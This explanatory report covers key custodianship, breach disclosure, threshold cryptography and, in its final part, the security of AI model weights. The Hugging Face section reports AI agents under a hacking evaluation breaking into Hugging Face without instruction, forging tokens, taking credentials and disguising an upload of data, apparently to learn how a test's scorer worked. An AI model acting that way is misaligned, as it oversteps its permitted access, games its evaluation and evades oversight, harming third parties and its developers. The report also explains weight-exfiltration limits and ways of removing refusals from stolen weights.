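These deadlines are for reports to the authorities. Providers must tell customers "without undue delay", with no set number of hours. Under the 24-hour rule, DigiNotar would have had to notify its supervisor by 20 July, which could then have warned the browser makers.

Since December 2023, the SEC has required companies listed in the United States to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response, an exception that resembles Coviello's argument but is narrower. The US attorney general can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

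The rule protects investors, whose interests can differ from those of customers. The RSA breach led EMC to take a $66 million charge, roughly 0.3 percent of its revenue of about $20 billion. EMC might have argued that this wasn't material, although the damage to its reputation would count too. The rule also doesn't apply to companies without public securities, such as LastPass and DigiCert.

Browser makers set strict deadlines for certificate authorities' public incident reports. In October 2024 DigiCert missed Mozilla's two-week limit for a full report because somebody had entered the wrong date in an internal tracker. It then had to file a second report, *Late incident report for bug 1925106*, to explain the delay. Mozilla's bug tracker labels the second report a "disclosure failure".

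### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

On 30 October 2023, shortly before its new rule took effect, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the SEC accused them of knowing about specific weaknesses and hiding them from investors. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it was the SEC's first case against a security chief and its first litigated fraud case over a listed company's cybersecurity disclosures.

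In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he ruled that the filings SolarWinds made in December 2020, days after learning of the backdoor, were not misleading. He also rejected the argument that the legal duty to maintain accounting controls extends to cybersecurity. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claims about the "Security Statement", a description of its security practices that SolarWinds had published before the attack.

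The remaining dispute was therefore about what SolarWinds had claimed before anyone knew of a breach, and had little to do with how quickly or fully a company should report one.

The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November they instead asked to end the case with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side pays the other's costs. The SEC said only that it was using its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement doesn't address what may have changed since July. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

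The SEC had more success with companies hacked in the same campaign. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid almost $7 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle charges that they had played down their breaches. Mimecast, an e-mail security company, had not disclosed how many encrypted customer credentials the intruders had accessed.

### Whether notice has become faster or fuller

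Across the seven cases, providers did not clearly get faster at telling customers. The delay between the provider's own detection and its first public notice was nine days for RSA and 42 for DigiNotar in 2011. It was one day for SolarWinds in 2020, 14 for LastPass, seven for Okta and 25 for Microsoft. DigiCert took about two weeks in 2026, counting from the discovery of the second machine. Seven famous breaches are also a poor sample because they exclude any that a provider kept secret.

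Comparing disclosures by the same company works a little better. Okta took two months to tell customers in 2022, when the hackers forced it to, and a week in 2023. Microsoft discovered another intrusion, by the group behind the SolarWinds attack, on 12 January 2024 and announced it seven days later. The SEC's rule had been in force for a month and may have helped Microsoft move faster than in 2023, when it had also needed time to shut out the forged tokens.

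There is better evidence that notices have become fuller, at least among certificate authorities. DigiNotar published nothing for six weeks. According to NewMaxx's summary, DigiCert's report included a file listing the certificates it had revoked, so customers could look up their own names. The report also gave the internet addresses from which the intruder had installed those certificates and identified three of DigiCert's own failures that had contributed to the breach.

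DigiCert also corrected the report in public. It first described the security sensor on the second machine as "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", so SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* blamed malfunctioning software. As Help Net Security noted, DigiCert then revised the report to say that nobody had installed or configured the sensor, which meant the failure was DigiCert's rather than the software's. Microsoft took six months to correct its account of the stolen key.

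Browser makers can put a certificate authority out of business for hiding something, but customers of a password manager or login service have no comparable power. Even DigiCert was much briefer where the browser makers' rules didn't apply. In a company post of 4 May about the Defender error, Hanspal mentioned the breach as a separate event involving "a limited number" of certificates.

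## Ways to divide or restrict custody of a key

The previous sections cover only providers that suffered a famous breach or made a serious mistake. They omit the custodians that kept intruders out and most of the firms that looked after their own keys and lost them, so they don't prove that other firms should avoid handing over their keys.

One argument for using a specialist is that many customers might not run the equipment safely themselves. NSA and CISA's *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024) recommends hardware security modules (HSMs) for keys to highly sensitive data, but warns that customers who take full charge of an HSM may create a new risk if they lack the resources to run it properly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Cloud Native Key Management Right for You* advises customers to leave their keys with the cloud provider unless they have a clear reason for something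 more complicated. Rob Joyce, when he was the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that the cloud can make computing more secure "but only if it is implemented right", and considered the concentration of critical data a drawback.

A fair comparison between custodians and organizations that hold their own keys would require the number of custodians in business each year, how many suffered break-ins (including any they kept secret) and how many customers each break-in exposed. It would also require the same figures for organizations that hold their own keys, matched by how much those keys are worth to a thief. Those figures are harder to collect, because a small firm may never learn that someone has copied its key. Among custodians, certificate authorities (CAs) come closest to providing the figures needed, because browser makers have a list of them and demand public incident reports.

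Even complete records might not settle the question. Suppose 40 custodians each operate for ten years. A yearly break-in risk of 0.5 percent for each would lead to about two break-ins on average, and a risk of 2 percent to about eight. One or two break-ins would favor the lower figure, but four or five would fit either about equally well. The custodian also needs to be safer than its customers by some margin, because a break-in there can expose all of them at once, as the one at RSA did.

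### Keys that customers keep

A break-in at the manufacturer doesn't expose a customer that creates its own token seeds. Such a customer also has less need for backup copies like RSA's, because it can load new seeds into the same tokens if it loses the old ones. But intruders can still steal the seeds from its login server.

NSA and CISA describe several arrangements for encryption keys that cloud customers can choose from. The last column below shows the worst case for each if an intruder takes over the provider's systems.

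| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the intruder could get |
|---|---|---|
| The provider creates and manages the key | Very little | The key and the data |
| The customer creates the key and imports it | When to replace or delete the key | The key and the data |
| The customer runs a dedicated HSM in the provider's data center | The device and its settings | Data that cloud services have decrypted |
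| The key stays in a system outside the provider | Where the key is and who may use it | Data that cloud services have decrypted |
| The customer encrypts everything before uploading it | The whole process | Encrypted files |

The second arrangement, often sold as "bring your own key", gives less protection than its name suggests, because the provider has a copy of the key once the customer imports it. The last arrangement gives the most protection, but NSA and CISA say it is incompatible with nearly every cloud service. For example, a provider can't search documents it can't read.

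Customers who share an HSM depend on the provider's software to keep their keys separate, so an attacker could sign up as a customer and look for a flaw in that software. A dedicated HSM removes that risk. Few customers choose one, and most who do are large organizations that must comply with regulations.

Government access is another reason not to leave a key with the provider. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the authorities in a provider's home country may force the provider to give them access to keys and forbid it to tell the customer. If the customer holds the key, the authorities have to go to the customer for it, though the provider could still give them any data its services have decrypted.

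A customer who loses the only copy of a key also loses the data it encrypts. Cloud providers offer some protection against accidental deletion by keeping a deleted key recoverable for a while, and they often guarantee its destruction only after several months. An intruder may also be able to recover the key during that time.

None of these arrangements replaces a CA, because a bank can't vouch for itself.

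### Rate limits, approvals and offline roots

A provider that has to hold a key can still restrict how its own systems use it, for example by limiting how many times a day an HSM will sign with it. Alder, the hypothetical firm from the first section, signs updates for 4,000 software makers. If each releases one update a week, Alder makes about 570 signatures a day. A limit of 1,000 a day would stop an intruder from signing 50,000 programs over a weekend, but it wouldn't stop the intruder who signed forty.

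Rate limits work best when the damage grows with the number of uses, as when a thief decrypts customer records one at a time. They do little to protect a CA's key, because an intruder who gets one signature on his own intermediate certificate can then issue certificates without the CA's key.

Approvals suit such a key better. The HSM signs only after, say, two people have each presented a credential. The HSM itself has to enforce this, because an intruder can bypass a check in another program, as happened at DigiNotar. Approvals take time, and if Alder's staff had to approve 570 updates a day, they would probably stop reading them.

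Some HSMs let customers install their own code to enforce such rules. NSA and CISA recommend disabling this feature on shared HSMs, because one customer might use it to access another's keys. A customer who needs unusual rules may therefore have to pay for a dedicated HSM.

A CA can keep its root key offline and use it only a few times a year, to sign certificates for intermediates, whose keys sign customers' certificates. An intruder on the network may be able to misuse an intermediate's key but can't reach the root key. The CA can then revoke that intermediate and sign a new one. Its customers need new certificates, but browsers can keep trusting the root. Keeping a key offline doesn't prevent mistakes by the people who handle it, as when eMudhra's staff made their weak copies during a formal key ceremony.

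### Splitting a secret into shares

All these measures leave the whole key in one place. In a threshold scheme, n parties each hold a share, and any k of them can use the key together.

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

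Shamir used geometry instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line.

Here is a 2-of-3 example. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. (A real scheme uses a far larger prime number.) The secret is 7, and the slope is a random number, in this case 12:

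$$q(x) = 7 + 12x \pmod{23}$$

$$q(1) = 19, \qquad q(2) = 31 \equiv 8, \qquad q(3) = 43 \equiv 20$$

The three custodians receive 19, 8 and 20. If custodians 1 and 2 combine their shares, they find the slope by subtracting, 8 − 19 = −11, which is 12 modulo 23. They then go back one step from custodian 1's share and get 19 − 12 = 7.

Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 5 with a slope of 14 would also give the share 19, as would a secret of 6 with a slope of 13. Each of the 23 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. For a larger k, the scheme uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

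The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 4, the shares become 11, 15 and 19. A thief who stole custodian 1's old share and custodian 2's new one would calculate 0 instead of 7. Unlike replacing a stolen key, replacing the shares leaves the public key unchanged, so customers don't have to do anything. The method works only if the custodians destroy their old shares.

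Shamir proposed using the scheme to sign company checks. Each executive would carry a card with one share, and a device would accept any three cards, rebuild the key, sign the check and then destroy the key. An intruder who controlled the device during signing could copy the whole key.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a method that avoids this weakness. It relies on the fact that the secret is a sum of multiples of the shares. For custodians 1 and 2, the multipliers are 2 and −1:

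$$2 \times 19 - 8 = 30 \equiv 7 \pmod{23}$$

In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes z = r + c × s. Here s is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a public number that depends on the message. Each custodian can compute part of this sum separately:

$$z_i = r_i + c \times \lambda_i \times s_i, \qquad z = z_1 + z_2$$

where sᵢ is the custodian's share and λᵢ the multiplier. Suppose c is 5 and the custodians choose the random numbers 3 and 10.

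- Custodian 1 computes 3 + 5 × 2 × 19 = 193, which is 9 modulo 23.
- Custodian 2 computes 10 − 5 × 8 = −30, which is 16.
- The two parts add up to 25, which is 2.

Someone with the whole key would have computed 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, which also reduces to 2. The custodians produced the same signature, but neither ever had the key, 7. They kept their shares to themselves and exchanged only partial results, which the random numbers disguise.

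The full method gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message, to prevent a kind of forgery that worked against earlier schemes. Signers must never reuse these numbers, because the other participants could then recover the key. The finished signature looks like any other of its type, so software that already supports that type can check it.

A trusted dealer can create the shares, but then the dealer briefly has the whole key. The custodians can instead generate the key jointly, so that no single machine ever contains it. Connolly and colleagues' method allows either. In their method, one participant who refuses to answer or sends a wrong number can make a signing attempt fail, and the others have to start again without that participant.

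Login tokens are harder to protect this way, because the function that computes their codes involves more than adding and multiplying by public numbers. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) calls for designs, and some researchers are working on versions of similar functions that several parties can compute together. By mid-October, NIST (2026) had listed 60 preliminary proposals, many of them for signatures, but had not confirmed a deadline for full submissions. A provider that adopts a threshold scheme today therefore has less official guidance than one that buys an HSM.

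### The risk of a shared cause

A threshold scheme is most useful when its custodians fail independently. The following numbers are invented to show how much this matters. Suppose each of three custodians has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its share to an intruder, and the intruder needs two shares. With p = 0.02, the chance that at least two custodians fail is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.001176 + 0.000008 \approx 0.12\%$$

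This is about one seventeenth of the 2 percent risk of a single custodian. Now add a 1 percent chance per year of an event that exposes all three, such as a flaw in software they all use:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.00118) \approx 1.1\%$$

The shared cause accounts for most of the risk. Halving each custodian's individual risk to 1 percent lowers the total only to about 1.03 percent, while halving the chance of the shared event lowers it to about 0.6 percent. Using different software in different companies could therefore help more than making each custodian a little more secure.

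Splitting the key still helps in this example, because a single custodian using the same software would also face the shared event, which would raise its risk from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

An intruder can also steal one share this year and another several years later. Excluding the shared event, the chance that two of the three custodians lose their shares over ten years is about 9 percent if they never replace the shares and about 1.2 percent if they replace them every year.

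### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) calls it the largest single-day hack up to then and attributes it to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team.

Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, which required several employees to approve a transaction. Each employee had a separate key, and a program on the blockchain counted the signatures before carrying out the transaction. Separate keys serve the same purpose as splitting one key. The employees reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe Wallet.

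The thieves attacked the web page through a developer at Safe Wallet. According to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, he had downloaded a fake stock-investment simulator, which gave them access to his computer. They then stole temporary credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that these credentials let them avoid the second-factor check, as stolen session tokens did at Okta, and that the thieves worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid standing out. On 19 February, after about two weeks in the account, they changed the page's code.

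The new code affected only Bybit. Two days later, Bybit's employees saw what looked like a routine transfer from the offline wallet to an online one. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, they were actually approving a request that gave the thieves control of the wallet's program. At least one key was in a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how the altered page sent the malicious request to this device. A hardware wallet, like an HSM, can stop someone from copying a key but still let its owner sign a malicious request.

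In an interim report that Bybit published, the security firm Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Safe Wallet confirmed that its own systems were the source, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

Bybit had protected itself against the theft of one employee's key, but its signers relied on the same company to show them what they were signing. Another signer using the same page would have made no difference. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each participant in a threshold scheme check the message before signing it and, for digital currency, check that the owners intended the transaction. At Bybit, one employee who read the request with different software on a separate computer might have noticed that it changed the wallet's program instead of moving money.

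### The IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, could not obtain the result of its 2025 election because one person lost a key. According to IACR (2025), members were choosing three directors and four officers. They voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots.

*When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's explanation. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three, so that no two could secretly read the votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could count the ballots. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

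The association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates. DIGIT reports that the association decided to require only two of the three trustees' keys in future and to write clearer instructions for the trustees. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results* reports that Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key, resigned.

The members lost some time, but they could vote again. If the key had protected a company's only archive, the company would have lost the archive for good.

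The table compares ways of storing a key. It assumes that every copy of the key or of a share has a 2 percent chance per year of being stolen and a separate 2 percent chance of being lost, with no shared causes. These figures are also invented.

| Arrangement | A thief gets the key | The owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 2% |
| Three complete copies in different places | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
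| Three shares, all needed | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Three shares, all needed, with one backup of each | 0.006% | 0.12% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Extra copies make a key harder to lose but easier to steal, while requiring every share does the opposite. The association's new rule makes both loss and theft unlikely, but it allows two trustees to read the votes without the third. If each trustee had kept a backup, the association could have kept requiring all three shares, with the same 0.12 percent risk of losing the result. Backups wouldn't have helped if a trustee had refused to take part, or had died without telling anyone where the backup was.

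## What the record implies for holding AI model weights

After most of the breaches described so far, someone could replace the stolen secrets, though it took RSA months. An AI company can't do that for its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has those numbers and the code to run them has the model, and the company can't switch off the copy.

### Keys and weights on the four points

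| | Signing keys and seeds | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the custodian holds | The power to sign or log in as somebody else | The model itself |
| How a thief uses it | Presents forgeries to systems that accept them | Runs the model on his own or rented machines |
| Who can notice | The custodian, and anyone who examines the forgeries | The custodian, mostly while the thief is copying |
| What it takes to replace it | A new key, and an end to trust in the old one | Nothing replaces it, though better models make it less valuable |

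The biggest difference is the chance of noticing the theft. A forged certificate or sign-in token is useful only when the thief presents it to someone else's system. That is why Chrome's built-in list could expose the forged Google certificate, and the State Department's log rule could expose Storm-0558. A thief can run stolen weights in a private data center without presenting them to anyone, so a custodian that misses the copying may never learn of the theft.

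The thief can also change the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. The company can't suspend his account or read his questions, as it could with a customer.

A stolen model loses much of its commercial value once the company releases a better one, but it keeps its abilities. A model that could find serious software flaws in March can still find them in December.

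### Readable weights and extra custodians

If a company encrypts its stored weights under a random key, a thief who copies only the encrypted file can't guess the key. But the chips that run a model multiply its weights with the user's input, and in practice they need the weights in readable form to do this. Encryption in storage therefore protects the weights from someone who takes a disk or a backup, but not from someone who controls the server while the model is running.

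A hardware security module (HSM) avoids this problem for signing keys because the key and the calculation are small enough to stay inside the device. By contrast, a model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes and needs about eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. A threshold scheme can divide the key to the stored file among several custodians, but it doesn't protect the weights once a server has decrypted them.

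Greater demand for a model also leads to more copies of its weights. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly. Every cloud provider that runs a model on its own machines has to protect a full copy of it, and each extra copy, like an extra copy of a key, gives a thief another chance to steal it.

Some copies of the weights may be on researchers' laptops rather than in a data center. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights there, though he expected this to become less common.

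### Transfer times and outbound limits

The size of a large model gives its owner one advantage that RSA didn't have. If a model has N weights of b bytes each and the thief can send r bits per second, copying takes

$$\text{time} = \frac{8 \times N \times b}{r}$$

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 48-byte private key | 48 bytes | Practically instant | Practically instant |
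| 40 million SecurID seeds | 640 megabytes | 5 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| The model, at one byte per weight | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days |
| The model, at half a byte per weight | 525 gigabytes | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days |

The intruders at RSA spent nine hours copying the seeds. At the same speed, the model would take about 20 months.

This is the reason for outbound limits, which cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The cap can be low because a model's answers are much smaller than the model. Suppose a group of servers produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at roughly four bytes each, or 3.2 megabits per second in total. If the company caps outbound data at that rate, a thief using the entire allowance would need 30 days to take the weights, and customers would complain on the first day about getting no answers. A thief using 1 percent of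 the allowance, which might escape notice, would need more than eight years.

A limit only gives defenders more time to notice an intrusion, and the breached providers were often slow to notice. DigiNotar took 32 days from the first intrusion, much longer than the 9.7 days in the table. Intruders went undetected at SolarWinds for 15 months, and the limit would have to be about 0.2 megabits per second to prevent the model from being fully copied in that time.

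A thief can also send less data by rounding each weight to four bits, which usually makes a model only slightly worse. The last row of the table assumes he does this. A patient thief could send the full-size copy at one megabit per second in 97 days, less time than Storm-0558 spent in Microsoft's network in 2021.

The limit has to apply to the total sent by all machines, because a thief who sends 10 megabits per second from each of a hundred machines can move the model in 2.3 hours. The company also has to exempt transfers to its own new data centers, because it needs to send weights there quickly. The thieves at RSA used an exception of this kind to reach the seeds.

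Network limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights to a pocket-sized drive. Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case didn't involve weights, but it shows that an insider can take valuable material slowly without setting off an alarm.

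### Confidential computing and the chip maker's keys

Confidential computing is meant to let a company run its model in a rented data center without trusting the cloud provider's administrators. In simplified form it works like this:

1. The chip maker puts a unique private key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The cloud provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory, and the AI chip refuses attempts by the rest of the server to read its own.
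3. The chips sign a report that includes a hash of the software they have loaded.
4. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved, then sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and runs the model.

A chip maker that certifies protected chips is a trust provider, like a certificate authority. Someone who stole its root key could certify an ordinary computer as a protected chip, and the owner of the weights would send that computer the key to them. Attackers have already stolen code-signing keys from one chip maker, Nvidia, though those keys were not used to certify chips.

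A thief may not need the root key, because the key from one genuine chip can also sign false reports. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processor always encrypted a given value at a given address the same way, so the researchers could spot repeated values and use the patterns to recover keys that Intel's processors use to sign reports that they are genuine. They also showed that an attacker with such keys could make AI work on Nvidia chips appear protected when it was not. Two related attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on an older type of memory.

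Intel and AMD replied that their technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. A cloud provider has physical access to its own servers, and a government may be able to demand that access. Confidential computing is therefore better at keeping out hackers and remote administrators than at stopping a provider determined to read the weights.

Some attacks don't require physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the server interfere with a program inside a protected machine on AMD processors. AMD has issued fixes. Confidential computing also can't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets an outsider read them, because the chips' report that the approved software is running will still be correct.

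### RAND's levels and what companies promise

In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for weights, each meant to stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
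| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

According to a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could use each. The report's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing. Nevo and the other co-authors thought no company could reach the top security level soon without help from governments.

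RAND has since applied the same approach to research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better and proposes five levels of protection for them. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. RAND writes that weights, by contrast, "can be centralized and secured". This makes weights easier to guard than techniques, but it also means a thief has only one file to look for.

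AI companies have adopted parts of this advice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had limited outbound traffic from the systems holding its weights and required two people to approve access to them. It didn't claim these measures would stop the most capable states or the best-placed insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well companies should protect models with certain dangerous abilities. These recommendations don't show which level Google has reached.

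Microsoft has rented out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia chips since 2024. Amazon says that the servers in its Nitro system give its staff no way to log in or read a customer's memory. NCC Group reviewed that claim in 2023 and found no gap in the design. The review is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but it doesn't establish that every server follows the design.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

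Hugging Face is a large-scale custodian of AI models and datasets, which it stores and distributes for many companies. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not told them to do this. The agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material that would help them pass the test.

Most models on the site are free to download, so copying them does no harm. An intruder could harm a host of this kind by copying a customer's private files, or by altering a public model that thousands of people then download under a trusted name.

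In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists what its agents reached. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets. On 12 July one agent used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge a token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Intruders had used the same method against Microsoft and the victims of the SolarWinds campaign.

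The customer content reported as accessed includes no model weights. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a finding that the intruders accessed no customer content except five datasets and affected no other models or datasets. The datasets' names suggest a connection to the hacking tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face to the same effect.

Hugging Face also found no sign that anyone had altered a public model. The agents changed one of its private code repositories and proposed the change for approval, but the proposal was closed without reaching the live system. In a separate attack on OpenAI's own package server, they swapped a trusted software image for one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines had run the substitute. The same swap would work on weights if the recipient checked only the file's name. Comparing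 the file's hash with one the model's maker has published elsewhere would expose it.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing was taken. The agents made such a review harder by encrypting a 16-megabyte archive, splitting it into five parts and uploading them to a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

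The outcome also doesn't show that private weights were safe there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had said they were looking for the solutions. Both aims are narrow, and an intruder with the same access but a different aim might have gone for a company's private model instead. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI, and their task did not include confirming OpenAI's own report. The list of what the agents took therefore depends on the accounts of the two companies and the forensic firms they hired.

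An outbound limit would have been of little use to Hugging Face. Its business is to let strangers download huge files quickly, so a large transfer looks normal. Many of the models it hosts are also small. A model with 700 million weights takes up about 700 megabytes at one byte per weight, slightly less than the file the agent downloaded with its forged token.

### Detection, disclosure and lockdown

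Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together exposed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It published that notice on 16 July, five days after the agents first got in. None of the seven providers compared earlier went from first intrusion to public notice as quickly.

The notice was also adequate by the test used for those providers, because it advised every user to replace access tokens and check recent activity. Hugging Face said it was still working out whether customers' data was affected and didn't yet know whose agents they were. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July and described in detail how the agents had got in and moved around.

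OpenAI was slower. On 19 July, an alert about its own systems led it to Hugging Face passwords that its agents had collected, and it told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity by then.

The investigation gave Hugging Face a reason to hold model weights itself. The company first sent the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company.

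Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords, keys and tokens. If the agents had copied a customer's private weights, those steps would not have secured the copies.

OpenAI also had to secure its own weights, because an unreleased research model had done most of the hacking. It reported that the model's whole family was locked down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. Companies save many versions of a model during training, and OpenAI missed this one for six days even while it was looking. It moved the weights to restricted storage, began re-encrypting them under new keys and removed the copies researchers could reach. These steps protect only the copies OpenAI has, though it has reported no sign that anyone took one.

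Its agents had also read 956 entries in OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't describe any of them as keys to model weights, but an intruder who wants encrypted weights would look for the decryption key in such a store.

OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections from its research computers to a short list of approved destinations. Separate firewalls enforce the list, and programs on those computers can't change it. OpenAI also watches for unusually large transfers. It hasn't published the maximum transfer rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy its weights out.

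The attack also makes RAND's table harder to apply. Its levels define attackers by how many experts, months and dollars they have, but these agents went from running code on one server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A small criminal group with similar agents might soon work at a speed that RAND expected only from a state.

### Known leaks and thefts

No leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its most advanced models. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a company may not notice the copying, or might notice and not disclose it. Microsoft, for example, had no logs that could show how its signing key was stolen.

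Smaller or less guarded models have leaked. In October 2022 an intruder copied the code and image models of NovelAI, a small company, and hobbyists soon built new models from them. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA as a public download, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove it, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The Meta and Mistral leaks didn't require a break-in, because people outside the companies already had the weights.

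### Where the comparison with keys fails

Browser makers dealt with DigiNotar's keys by refusing to accept them. Stolen model weights can't be blocked this way, because there is no root store to remove them from and whoever holds them can run the model without anyone else's acceptance.

An outsider can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. This method, known as distillation, usually produces an imperfect copy, but it means that keeping the weights in a perfectly secure machine would not fully protect what the company has built. Signing keys don't have this weakness, because signatures from a well-designed scheme don't reveal even that much about the key that made them.

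A theft of model weights also harms different people. The theft at RSA exposed its customers, who could demand new tokens or move to a competitor. Customers who use an AI model through a cloud may lose nothing when someone steals the model's weights. The developer loses a commercial advantage, but if the thief uses the model for hacking, the victims may be people who have never dealt with the developer and have no contract requiring it to guard the weights.
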